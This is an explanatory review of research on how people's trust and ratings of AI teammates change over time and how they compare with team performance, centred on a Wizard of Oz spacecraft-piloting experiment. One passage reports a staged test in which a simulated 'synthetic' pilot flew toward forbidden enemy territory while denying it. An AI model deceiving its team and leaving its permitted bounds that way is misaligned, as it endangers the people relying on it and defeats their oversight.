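# How people judge AI teammates over time, and how those judgements compare with team results

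## What is an AI teammate, and what do people judge about it?

An AI teammate is an AI system that has its own role in a team's shared task and does more than answer requests. A team with at least one human and at least one such system is a human-AI team. People in these teams judge how much the AI helps, how far it leads, and how much to trust it. Their judgements change as the work goes on, and researchers often collect them alongside the team's results. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies of humans working with AI and found that researchers had examined performance most often, followed by trust.

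People's opinions of an AI teammate don't always match their team's results. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings in three sessions at least a day apart. Some teams had three participants as pilots, while others had two participants and "Alice", which the experimenters introduced as an advanced AI. Trust in Alice rose from each session to the next, but the teams with Alice fell behind the human-only teams. The difference in rings passed was too small to distinguish from chance in the first session but was clear in the second and third.

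A pilot flying with Alice sees the rings go by and Alice at work, but not the score of another team that has a person in Alice's seat. The pilot's rising trust is therefore not irrational. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the trust was about and what the team's score is compared with.

### Teammate or tool

The easiest difference to see is initiative. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that joined the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It added comments to bug reports when told to, as any assistant would. But it could also read a discussion in the team chat and file a bug that nobody had asked for, or schedule a meeting because the conversation seemed to need one.

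A teammate also has a role, which is its own part of the job. Alice controlled the spacecraft's speed, and the two human pilots controlled its direction. Having separate roles makes teammates interdependent, meaning that what one achieves depends on what the others do. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) take four degrees of interdependence from the psychology of human teams. In "pooled" work, the loosest, everyone contributes separately and the contributions add up. In "sequential" work, one member must finish before the next can start. "Reciprocal" work goes back and forth between two members at a time, and in "intensive" work all the members interact at once. The spacecraft is near the intensive end, since a well-judged turn is of little use at the wrong speed. Hughes and Habli add that a team normally exists for more than one interaction, while a tool need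 not.

Much of the research on AI teammates studies systems that don't meet these criteria. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team, and Qadri and colleagues point out that nearly half of the literature looks at an assistant, where one person and one AI take turns and the person always starts. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) had already complained in *AI-teaming* that many AI "team members" in experiments are better viewed as tools. The same label covers both a person and a face-recognition system deciding who may enter a building, and two people flying a reconnaissance mission with an AI. There is no obvious reason why trust should develop the same way in both.

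*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field's history, traces the dispute over the word "teammate" to two visions of computing from the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a partner that people work with to make decisions, while Douglas Engelbart wanted machines that extend the human intellect and stay under human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now sides with Engelbart, rejecting the teammate metaphor in favor of "supertools".

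People who object to calling AI systems "teammates" often argue that the systems lack robust mental models (a working picture of the task and of the other people involved) and have little self-awareness. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group* presents this objection alongside the usual reply, which is that search-and-rescue dogs lack human cognition but still work in teams with people. This seems a good reply, because it shows that a teammate need not think like a person, but one would still have to show that a given AI does for its team what the dog does for its handler.

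Kargarnovin and colleagues go further and argue that people should view AI as a genuine teammate rather than a tool, to improve collaboration. Hoffa notes in *Teammate or tool?* that Asana and Microsoft already present their AI agents as teammates.

*What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026) tested whether calling an AI a "teammate" improves how people judge it. The study focused on "mind perception", the degree to which people credit something with agency, such as planning and pursuing goals, and conscious experience, such as having feelings. Among 751 employees who used AI at work, those who saw it as more of a teammate also credited it with more of a mind. In a later experiment, 505 students read about a new AI joining their team, described as either a "tool" or a "teammate". The word "teammate" led them to see more agency in the AI, which in turn raised how useful they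 expected it to be. But with mind perception held constant, the same word made the AI seem less useful and harder to interact with, and made the students less willing to deal with it. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the word may also raise worries, such as a threat to one's job.

These students rated an AI that did not exist, so none of them had worked with it. The experiment therefore provides only limited evidence about teams that have worked with an AI for months. It does show that a description can change people's opinion of an AI even when the AI's behavior stays the same. Participants in studies of "AI teammates" have usually heard that phrase, which may have affected their ratings.

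*Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate* offers a more useful way to handle the dispute. The paper, by ten researchers at BritCHI 2026, a London conference on human-computer interaction, proposes a conceptual scheme and reports no new experiments. According to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the research centre where two of the ten work, the scheme separates three questions. The functional question is what a system does and how independently it does it. The experiential question is how people perceive the system and behave towards it. The normative question is what role the system should have, including who answers for its decisions.

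The answers can differ for the same system. An AI might do a colleague's work, and its team might think of it as a colleague, but it would not follow that it can carry a colleague's legal responsibility. People's experience can also be inconsistent. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2026) uses "relational dissonance" to mean a gap between how people say they regard an AI and how they deal with it. Ratings of helpfulness, leadership and trust belong to the experiential question, so they are good evidence of how members experience the AI but only indirect evidence of what it contributes.

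### Helpfulness, leadership and trust

Perceived helpfulness is how much members say a teammate contributed to the result. Qin and colleagues asked, "How helpful was each of your teammates in reaching the final solution?" Perceived leadership is how much members say a teammate acted as a leader. For this they asked, "How much did each of your teammates act as a leader in today's experiment?" The answer options for both were "Not at all", "A little" and "Very well". Participants rated every teammate, so Alice's ratings can be compared with those of a human in the same seat.

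People use the word "trust" for a feeling, a decision and a habit. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and many researchers have adopted this definition. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust in this sense applies only when someone wants something from the agent, is unsure of getting it, and stands to lose if the agent fails.

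Qin and colleagues do not print the wording of their trust question. In an example from Harris-Watson and colleagues' questionnaire, people rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they would "reveal information to the AI that I don't want others to know about". This is a reasonable question about vulnerability but would be an odd one to ask about a pilot, so two studies that both report "trust" may well have asked about different things.

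Reliance is how people behave towards the AI, such as whether they follow it, check its work or override it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect reliance. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it, and somebody who reports high trust may still check everything.

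The team outcome is a result that can be measured without asking the members for their opinion, such as a score, a time, an error rate or a grade from an outside judge. Members may trust their AI and rely on it, and the AI may do its own part well, but the team may still do badly because the people in it have stopped talking to each other. Even a well-made questionnaire about teamwork does not measure the outcome. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) built two scales, one for how cooperative a partner seems and one for the sense of being a team. They state that both scales measure the experience of cooperation, not its outcomes.

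Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how well it performs. Lee and See describe cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and missed out on their potential benefits. Whether a rise in trust is good or bad therefore depends on how well the system works.

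Lee and See also consider the "resolution" of trust, meaning how much it changes when a system's capability changes. Resolution is poor if the system gets much better or worse and people's trust barely changes. Trust can also differ between a system's functions, which a single overall rating would not show. For example, a pilot might trust Alice to hold a steady speed but not to slow down in time for a narrow ring.

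Calibration, though, concerns the AI's own performance. A team could trust its AI exactly as much as that performance warrants and still do worse than it would with a person in that role. The spacecraft teams may be an example, because the pilot they had come to trust was an expert.

### The person behind the AI

An experimenter who knew the task well played Alice, working the speed control from a monitor and speaking through a voice changer. This is a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI.

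Researchers first used the method to study machines that could talk and cooperate before anyone could build one. It is still useful because, if the hidden player behaves just as an ordinary human teammate would, any difference between the "AI" team and the human-only team must come from what people believe about their teammate. Schmutz and colleagues describe one such study, in which participants said in interviews that having an AI in the team had made it harder to build a shared understanding of the task. All their teammates had been human, and Schmutz and colleagues attributed the complaint mainly to the participants' views of AI.

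A study in which a hidden expert plays the AI cannot show how a real AI would do. The expert makes human mistakes and works at human speed, and people who trust "Alice" are trusting a competent person under a false name. A low team score may result from people's belief that they are working with a machine, or from how this particular person played the part, but it is not evidence against any existing AI system.

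This limitation affects a good part of the evidence. Qadri and colleagues report that earlier experiments usually used Wizard of Oz set-ups, chatbots for a single user or video-game bots, often with groups of strangers brought together for the experiment. Their own study involved a real agent and real teams, but it relied on interviews with 17 people about their reactions to the agent and did not measure whether their teams got more done.

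### Better than what?

Suppose a team of two people and an AI scores 60 points in its first week and 70 in its fifth. One might use any of three standards to judge whether the AI has been good for the team.

One comparison is with the team's own past, and by that standard the team has improved. This is the only comparison members can make themselves, but it is weak because people get better at most things with practice, so the team might have reached 70 anyway. Ideally, we would compare the team's result with what the same team would have achieved without the AI, or with a person in its place.

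A human-only team that does the same task, with a person in the AI's role, comes closer to that. If three people with five weeks' practice score 75, the team with the AI is behind. If they score 65, it is ahead, even though its own performance is the same. It also matters which counterfactual a study uses. A manager who can't afford a third person wants to know how two people would do without the AI, which a comparison with three people does not show.

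The last yardstick is whichever does better alone, the human or the AI. If the AI scores 85 by itself and the team scores 70, working with people has lowered the score by 15 points, however the team compares with a human-only team. This is often the hardest test to pass. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a finding that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with gains more likely where people could rely on the AI appropriately. In a simulated emergency response that Schmutz and colleagues describe, AI-only teams did best, human-only teams came second and mixed teams did worst.

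A Wizard of Oz study does not allow the last of these three comparisons, because it has no AI that could work alone. The spacecraft experiment allows the other two, and they give different results. The teams with Alice showed no significant change in score from their own first session, but they scored clearly lower than the human-only teams from the second session on.

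## What happened when teams rated an AI over three sessions?

Few experiments on AI teammates collect ratings on several days and also have human-only teams do the same task. The spacecraft experiment by Qin and colleagues does both, which makes it possible to compare changes in people's opinions with changes in a score. But the experiment was small, and the two kinds of team differed in more than whether they had an "AI", so the conclusions one can draw depend a good deal on the details.

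### The task and the teams

The story comes from Apollo 13, the 1970 Moon mission whose three astronauts worked different controls to bring a damaged spacecraft home. In the virtual-reality version, the yaw pilot steers left and right, the pitch pilot steers up and down, and the thrust pilot sets the speed. Each looks out of a different window and sees only part of what lies ahead.

Each trial has 15 rings. The first five are the easiest, with a radius 2.5 times that of the spacecraft. The next five have a radius twice the spacecraft's, and the last five 1.5 times. Random turbulence disturbs the steering, so the yaw and pitch pilots have to keep correcting it. The thrust pilot also has to act. *Physiologically-Informed Predictability of a Teammate's Future Actions Forecasts Team Performance* (Qin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the same task with human-only teams. Its trials lasted at most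 55 seconds, but a spacecraft at its default speed needed at least 60 seconds to pass all the rings.

The rule about talking changed every five trials. The pilots had to stay silent, could use only command words such as "up" or "slower", or could talk freely.

A team's score is the number of rings it passes, up to 675 in a session of 45 trials and 2,025 over all three sessions. A trial ends when the spacecraft hits a ring, misses one or runs out of time, so small differences in flying change the score a lot. A team with a 95% chance of passing each ring will pass about 10 of the 15 rings in a trial on average, while a team with a 90% chance will pass only about 7. Pilots could easily fail to notice such a difference while flying.

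In the first phase of the experiment, newcomers to the task flew in teams of three. In the second, pairs of new participants flew with Alice, who always had the thrust controls. The same expert, trained to behave consistently from trial to trial, played Alice for every team. The final analysis covers 10 human-only teams and 12 human-AI teams.

### Ratings and scores by session

The pilots rated their teammates after each session. Qin and colleagues compared the helpfulness and leadership ratings for Alice with those that human-only teams gave their own thrust pilot. The trust ratings are only for Alice.

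In the table below, P is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work. The last row gives the score gap in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary among teams of the same kind. Qin and colleagues do not report the gap in this form, but it can be calculated from their test statistics and the number of teams.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
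|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Alice lower than a human thrust pilot (P = 0.038) | not stated | negligible difference |
| Leadership | Alice lower than a human thrust pilot (P = 0.009) | not stated | negligible difference |
| Trust in Alice | starting level | higher than in session 1 (P = 0.010) | higher than in session 2 (P = 0.005) |
| Rings passed | no significant difference (P = 0.11) | human-only teams ahead (P = 0.003) | human-only teams ahead (P = 0.001) |
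| Size of the score gap | about 0.7 | about 1.4 | about 1.6 |

After the first session, pilots rated Alice, the AI, lower than other pilots rated a human in the same seat, although the teams' scores did not clearly differ. After the third session, the ratings were about equal but the teams with Alice scored much lower, so the questionnaires alone would have given too favourable a picture of how the AI was doing.

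Over all three sessions, the human-only teams led by about two standard deviations (P = 0.0001). If you picked one team of each kind at random, the human-only team would do better about nine times in ten.

The session-by-session pattern is less certain. The gap in session 1 was 0.7 standard deviations, which most researchers would call medium to large, but it was not statistically significant because 22 teams are too few to detect a gap of that size reliably. The data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from zero to about 1.6 standard deviations in session 1, and from about 0.7 to 2.6 in session 3. These ranges overlap a great deal, so the two kinds of team may have been just as far apart in the first session as in the last.

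Qin and colleagues do not report a test of whether the change over the sessions differed between the two kinds of team, which would be needed to show that the gap grew. In their results they infer that human-only teams gain more from experience, but in their discussion they call the gap stable. Scores did not change significantly over the three sessions for either kind of team (P = 0.079 for the human-only teams and 0.061 for those with Alice), which gives little support to the idea that only the human-only teams were learning.

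The ratings have a similar problem. "Negligible" in session 3 means that the test found no clear difference, and the scale was too coarse to detect a subtle one. Two pilots rated each thrust pilot, choosing from three answers each, so a team's combined rating could take only five values. If both had already given a good teammate the top answer, they could not rate a better one higher.

The evidence for a first-session difference in helpfulness is also weaker than it looks. Testing each of the three sessions separately raises the chance of a false positive, and the printed P values are not corrected for this. The usual correction multiplies each P value by three. The difference in leadership is then still significant, at about 0.03, but the P value for helpfulness rises to 0.11. The score gaps in sessions 2 and 3 remain clearly significant after the same correction.

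Even if the ratings did converge, Alice's may not have risen. Qin and colleagues write that ratings of the AI improved significantly, but they report a test of change over time only for trust. In their human-only study of 17 teams, ratings of teammates' helpfulness fell from session to session (P < 0.001) while the teams' scores rose, and higher helpfulness ratings went with worse performance. They suggest that people become more critical as they get to know each other, or that a high rating reflects a pilot who relies heavily on the others. If ratings of the human thrust pilots also fell in the main experiment, that could explain part of the convergence.

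The human thrust pilot may not have been the same person each time, either. In the human-only study, participants took randomly assigned seats at every session. If the main experiment followed the same procedure, the session 3 ratings compare Alice, by then very familiar with the controls, with people who may have been using them for the first time. This should have helped Alice's ratings and hurt the human-only teams' scores, but those teams still scored higher.

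### What the pilots did differently

The yaw and pitch pilots who flew with Alice pressed their controls far more often than those in human-only teams. The difference was more than 2.5 standard deviations for each role, by the same conversion as before, and was already present in session 1. Alice pressed about as often as the human thrust pilots did (P = 0.74). Qin and colleagues think that participants who doubted the AI overcompensated for its supposed shortcomings, and that the extra steering upset the team's coordination.

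This is plausible, but the extra presses could be a result of bad flying as well as a cause, since a spacecraft that has drifted off course needs more correcting. They could also be a reaction to speed, since an expert may choose a speed at which two beginners cannot steer comfortably. The number of times Alice pressed the controls doesn't measure the spacecraft's speed.

A difference this large is also a reason to check the equipment. Turbulence affects the steering but not the speed. If it had been somewhat stronger in the second phase, the yaw and pitch pilots would have had to press more, but Alice would not have, and the scores would have dropped. There is no sign that this happened, and Qin and colleagues describe a single set-up for both phases. But because all the teams of one kind flew before any of the other kind, the study can't rule it out.

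Teams with Alice also spoke less often (P = 0.048) and for less time (P = 0.015) than human-only teams. In the teams with Alice, she did more of the talking than the participants. As the rings got harder, human-only teams talked slightly more, while teams with Alice talked less.

The human-only teams outscored the teams with Alice by about 1.6 standard deviations in the trials where everyone could talk freely, and by about the same amount in the trials where nobody was allowed to speak. Within each kind of team, the rule on talking made no measurable difference to the score. These results count against Qin and colleagues' suggestion that the reduced talk may have contributed to the lower scores of the teams with Alice.

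The two kinds of team did not differ clearly on the easy rings (P = 0.44), but the human-only teams did better on the intermediate rings (P = 0.027) and the hard ones (P = 0.049). Qin and colleagues conclude that an AI teammate harms performance more when the task is demanding. They may be right, but the order of the rings could also explain the difference on the hard ones. The hard rings come last, and a team reaches them only in trials where it has already passed ten others. A team that makes slightly more mistakes early on will reach the hard rings less often, and so pass fewer of them, even if it flies through them just as well.

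The participants' physiological responses differed between the two situations, although none of the recordings measures trust directly. In human-only teams, the pilots' pupils widened as they approached a ring, narrowed just before it and widened again afterwards. With Alice, the pupils were wider throughout and this pattern was weaker, which Qin and colleagues interpret as steady, raised arousal.

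Pilots with Alice also blinked more (P = 0.037), which Qin and colleagues interpret as lower engagement or higher mental load. These two problems need different remedies. The result also comes mostly from yaw pilots, who blinked significantly more with Alice in sessions 2 and 3. Pitch pilots did not blink significantly more with Alice in any session.

Qin and colleagues used EEG to measure how closely the yaw and pitch pilots' brain activity moved together in four frequency bands. In the theta band, which they link to extra effort to coordinate, synchrony was higher with Alice (P = 0.026). In the alpha and beta bands, which they link to focused attention, it was slightly higher in the human-only teams, but the difference was not significant. They still propose alpha and beta synchrony as a possible marker of good teamwork, because it was associated with higher scores among the human-only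 teams. In their study of 17 human-only teams, which used a different measure of synchrony, they found no significant relation between EEG synchrony and performance.

Qin and colleagues suggest that growing trust did not bring better scores because the AI could not form a shared mental model, or common picture of the task, with its teammates, and had limited ability to adapt to them. This explanation fits poorly with their method, because Alice was a person, and people can do both. A version of it might still hold if the participants stopped trying to predict Alice because they believed they were flying with a machine, or if the instruction to be consistent kept the experimenter from adapting. But the experiment did not measure shared mental models, so this remains a guess.

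### Were the two groups comparable?

Qin and colleagues do not say that they chose at random which participants would fly with Alice. The people who signed up for the second phase may have differed from those who signed up for the first, perhaps in their experience with video games, which could easily matter in a task like this.

The groups also lost teams at very different rates. Of the 23 human-only teams, 13 were dropped from the analysis, compared with 1 of the 13 pairs who flew with Alice. Five of the human-only teams did not complete all three sessions, and eight had technical problems with their computers or EEG equipment. A team of three people is more likely than a pair to include someone who misses an appointment or has a faulty headset, so some imbalance is expected. The technical failures probably had little to do with how well a team flew. The five incomplete teams are more worrying,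 because people who are doing badly or not getting along have less reason to come back. If such teams were more likely to drop out, the remaining human-only teams would be better than average, and the comparison would overstate how well human-only teams perform.

Some of this loss may have been avoidable, because counting rings doesn't require a clean brain recording. In their human-only study, Qin and colleagues kept 17 of 18 teams for the scores and ratings, and excluded teams with faulty recordings only from the analyses that used those recordings. Doing the same here might have left several more teams in the main comparison.

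The participants wore headsets and used hand controllers, while Alice watched a 32-inch monitor and used a keyboard. Alice was also an expert, whereas human-only teams had a third beginner in the thrust seat. That expertise would seem to be an advantage, which makes the low scores of the teams with Alice more surprising. But because the label, expertise, equipment and phase all changed together, the experiment did not isolate the effect of calling a teammate an AI.

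A cleaner design would vary only whether teams are told that a teammate is an AI. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes an experiment with 46 all-human teams, in which the researchers led some participants to believe that one or more of their teammates were autonomous agents. However, the analysis of how participants experienced this relies on interviews. A similar spacecraft experiment would put a newcomer in the thrust seat of every team, with the same headset and voice changer, and tell half the teams that the newcomer was an AI.

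### Was Alice undervalued?

Qin and colleagues show that Alice's ratings were at first lower than those of a human in the same seat. They write that participants "undervalued" Alice's contributions, but they do not show what those contributions were worth. The teams with Alice may well have been somewhat behind already in session 1, in which case a lower rating for helpfulness "in reaching the final solution" could have been fair.

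The reason to think Alice was underrated is that an expert should control the speed better than a beginner. This is a reasonable assumption, but the study did not establish it. Researchers could check it by looking at the thrust pilot's own part of the job, for example by counting the trials each team lost because it ran out of time.

Leadership ratings are even harder to check, because there is no score for leadership. Alice talked more than the participants did, and they might have seen this as leading or as chatter. Someone may also give a low leadership rating because they believe an AI shouldn't lead, which would not mean they misjudged what Alice did.

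By session 3, pilots rated Alice about as highly as a human thrust pilot, even though teams with Alice did much worse than teams with a human in that role. This could mean that they overrated Alice, but a team's score also depends on its yaw and pitch pilots. If those pilots were oversteering, Alice may have deserved the high ratings.

The evidence for the rise in trust is stronger. It compares each participant's ratings across sessions, so differences between the two groups do not affect it, and the rise is large and steady enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0007 over the three sessions). It is hard to interpret, though, because the wording of the question is unknown and there are no ratings of trust in a human thrust pilot, who might have gained more trust than the AI did.

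The score gap is also unlikely to be due to chance, although its cause is uncertain. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can grow to trust a teammate more while their team remains behind others doing the same task. It does not show that an AI teammate makes teams worse, or that the teams with Alice fell further behind as trust grew.

### Other experiments with human-only teams

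Results were more mixed when teams worked with a real AI in an escape room in Pisa. In *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks*, Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues (2026) gave three-member teams 25 minutes to solve four puzzles and get out. Twenty teams had three students, and the other 57 had two students and a version of ChatGPT that listened and replied by voice. Depending on the team, ChatGPT appeared as a plain computer box, an on-screen avatar or a lifelike humanoid robot called Abel.

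About 85% of the human-only teams escaped, compared with 67% of the teams with an AI. The rate was 78% with Abel, 69% with the box and 57% with the avatar. Human-only teams also did better in the spacecraft, but here the difference was not statistically reliable.

Teams with an AI did better on other measures. They made about half as many errors per completed puzzle as human-only teams (3.8 against 7.3, P = 0.05). They also solved the first puzzle, which involved anagrams, in about 250 seconds on average, compared with 400 for human-only teams. This was the only puzzle with a reliable difference in time, and it is the kind of word problem that suits a language model. Results also varied more among teams with an AI, with some escaping very quickly and others getting stuck. Cominelli and colleagues suggest that the AI may have made teams more cautious, leading them to make fewer wrong guesses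 but also explore fewer ideas.

Which kind of team did better therefore depends on whether one counts escapes, errors or minutes. The spacecraft experiment measured team performance only by the number of rings, so it could not have shown this kind of disagreement between measures. The escape-room AI was also less of a teammate than Alice, because it had no controls of its own and the students mostly used it to answer questions.

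Each team played the escape room only once, so the results cannot show how opinions change over time. In a questionnaire at the end, students who felt more connected to their group tended to come from teams that had escaped faster and made fewer errors. Each additional point on the connection question was associated with an escape about 67 seconds faster. But the students answered after they knew how the game had ended, so success may have made them feel closer to their group.

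Teams that include an AI sometimes outscore all-human teams, as they did in a simulated emergency response in *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021). Members also rated how well their team thought together, and these ratings did not predict performance. So opinions can fail to match results even when teams with an AI score higher.

*Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming* reports an experiment in which both groups had the same starting point, unlike in the spacecraft study. In each of 67 teams, two people first worked together for 20 minutes. A third teammate, either another human or an AI, then joined them for a second 20-minute task. The first task shows what each pair was like together before the newcomer arrived.

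The teams with an AI felt less cohesive, and their members identified less with the team. They also identified less with the AI than with their human partner. Psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished, did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team. These findings resemble the unenthusiastic response to Alice in session 1, and the teams had only 20 minutes together, which left little time for attitudes to improve. The findings cannot show whether members' impressions matched their team's actual performance, because the teams rated their own performance.

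## Does trust in an AI teammate rise or fall with experience?

In Qin and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, trust in the AI teammate, Alice, rose from each session to the next. However, Schmutz and colleagues write in their 2024 review that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people start out overestimating what the AI can do. They write that trust builds in human-only teams.

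One of the works they cite for the decline is a 2020 review by Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley, who describe both rises and declines in trust, depending on the form the AI takes. Trust in robots tends to start low and rise with contact, as it might with a new colleague, while trust in virtual assistants and in AI embedded in other software tends to start high and fall.

If experience moves trust towards the level the AI's record supports, trust can rise or fall, depending on whether it started too low or too high. To interpret an experiment, we therefore need to know how much participants trusted the AI at the start and what they saw it do.

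### A decline with staged failures

In *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), participants worked with a "synthetic" pilot to photograph targets from a remotely piloted aircraft in a simulator. Trust in the pilot fell over time in low-, medium- and high-performing teams, and was lowest in the low-performing ones. People in the low- and medium-performing teams also reported less trust in their human teammate.

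*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, an earlier conference paper by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, describes the set-up. Each of the 22 teams had a navigator and a photographer, and a trained experimenter secretly played the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary over text chat. The teams flew ten missions in two long sessions, one or two weeks apart. They answered 25 questions about trust after the fourth mission and again after the tenth.

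The experimenters also staged failures. Information displays broke down, and the pilot misunderstood messages or failed to anticipate what the team needed. In the last ten minutes of the tenth mission, the experimenters simulated a cyber-attack in which the pilot flew the aircraft towards enemy territory while denying that it was going there. The second trust questionnaire followed that mission.

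The fall in trust is unsurprising, because the participants had just watched their teammate head for a forbidden area and lie about it. That could lower their trust even if they hadn't overestimated the pilot at the start. Trust also fell in the teams that performed well, because they faced the attack too. Every team had a synthetic pilot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have forgiven a human for the same behaviour.

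I take this result as evidence that people notice when a teammate becomes less trustworthy, rather than as evidence that trust in AI falls with familiarity.

### A month with a pet-feeding robot

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, measured trust more often. They asked 110 people to imagine leaving a cat at home for a 28-day safari, with a robot to feed it. Each day, the participants chose between a jungle trip, which came with an entertaining video, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

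| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Most of the rise in trust came in the first week. As trust grew, people checked less, which made them less able to notice the malfunction, and 64 of the 110 cats died.

The same participants' answers could support either side of the dispute, depending on when the researchers asked about trust. The study would have counted as evidence that trust rises with experience if it had ended after three weeks. If the researchers had asked only at the beginning and the end, as many do, they would have found a decline from 5.0 to 3.4.

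Ullrich and colleagues also varied what people knew beforehand. Half saw a video of the robot preparing the food correctly, and half saw it fail. Initial trust was 6.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second. After a week of good service, it was 7.6 and 6.8, and a small difference remained in week 3. Customer reviews had a weaker effect, which disappeared within a week. After the malfunction, people who had read good reviews trusted the robot less (2.98) than people who had read bad ones (3.87), possibly because they felt misled.

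The cat was imaginary, and participants rated the robot as only moderately realistic. A pet feeder is also a tool rather than a teammate, since it does its job alone. Still, the study shows well how a long run of successes can raise people's trust in a system even when they learn nothing about the conditions under which it fails.

### Mistakes and repair

Real teammates usually make small mistakes and carry on working. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Guo (2026) compared how people respond when a human or a robot makes the same mistake. Forty participants built block figures by following spoken instructions. Half had a human partner who followed a script, and half had Navel, a robot with humanlike features.

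The first round went well. In the second, the partner's instructions contained a deliberate error, and the partner then admitted fault. Before the third round, it apologised, explained the error and promised to be more careful, and its instructions in that round were correct. After each round, participants rated their trust, with separate questions about the partner's competence, its benevolence (whether it cared about them) and their willingness to depend on it.

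| | Partner | After round 1 | After the mistake | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to depend | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

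Guo had expected the robot to lose more trust than the human because of the "perfect automation schema", the idea that people expect machines to be flawless and judge their errors more harshly. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues that offers some support for this idea. People in that experiment lost more trust in an algorithm than in a human who had made the same mistake. In Delft, however, overall trust dropped by 1.3 points for the human and about 0.3 for the robot, and the robot's drop might be due to chance. By the end, trust in the robot was higher than at the start.

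The mistake lowered the robot's competence rating almost exactly as much as the human's, so the separate ratings don't support the idea that people forgive robots more readily. The robot's overall score held up because its benevolence rating, which started very low, rose by more than a point in the same round. Participants gave these ratings after the robot had admitted the mistake, and perhaps they hadn't expected a robot to do that.

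The thesis can't show how much the apology helped restore trust, because every participant received both an apology and a third round without errors, and that round might have restored trust by itself. Separating the two effects would require a group whose partner got the next figure right without apologising. The groups were also small, and Guo assigned people to them partly by availability and travel time rather than purely at random.

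### Keeping count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020) present a mathematical model of how trust changes in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They work at the University of Michigan and are not connected with the Delft thesis. Their model incorporates three findings from earlier research: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it stabilizes over repeated use.

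In the model, a person keeps two running totals, α for successes and β for failures. Expected trust is the first total's share of the whole:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight *w*_f to β. The two totals define a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. Its average is the share above, and it narrows as the totals grow.

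Suppose someone starts with a success total of 6 and a failure total of 4, so trust is 6/10, or 0.60. Four successes with a weight of 1 each bring the totals to 10 and 4, and trust rises to 0.71. One failure with a weight of 3 then brings them to 10 and 7, and trust drops to 0.59, slightly below where it started.

How much trust changes depends on the size of the starting totals as well as their ratio. Someone who begins with 60 and 40 also has a trust of 0.60, but the same five events leave it at 0.60, to two decimal places. This person has firmer expectations, so the same evidence changes their trust less.

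If the AI succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust eventually approaches

*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f)

The starting totals do not appear in this formula, so in the long run trust rises if it began below this level and falls if it began above it. The table shows the calculation for two people who both weight failures three times as heavily as successes. One starts with totals of 6 and 4, and the other with 8.5 and 1.5.

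| | AI succeeds 8 times in 10 | AI succeeds 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after ten tasks, starting from 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Trust after ten tasks, starting from 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Long-run level for both | 0.57 | 0.75 |

When the AI succeeds nine times in ten, one person's trust rises and the other's falls, although both have seen the same performance. Studies could therefore reach conflicting results even if the AI were the same and people learned in the same way.

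Under the formula, trust settles at the AI's actual success rate if successes and failures have equal weight. If failures weigh more, it settles lower, so a person may work with an AI that succeeds 90% of the time and never trust it above 0.75. This caution is reasonable when a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, but trust is then no longer an estimate of how often the AI succeeds.

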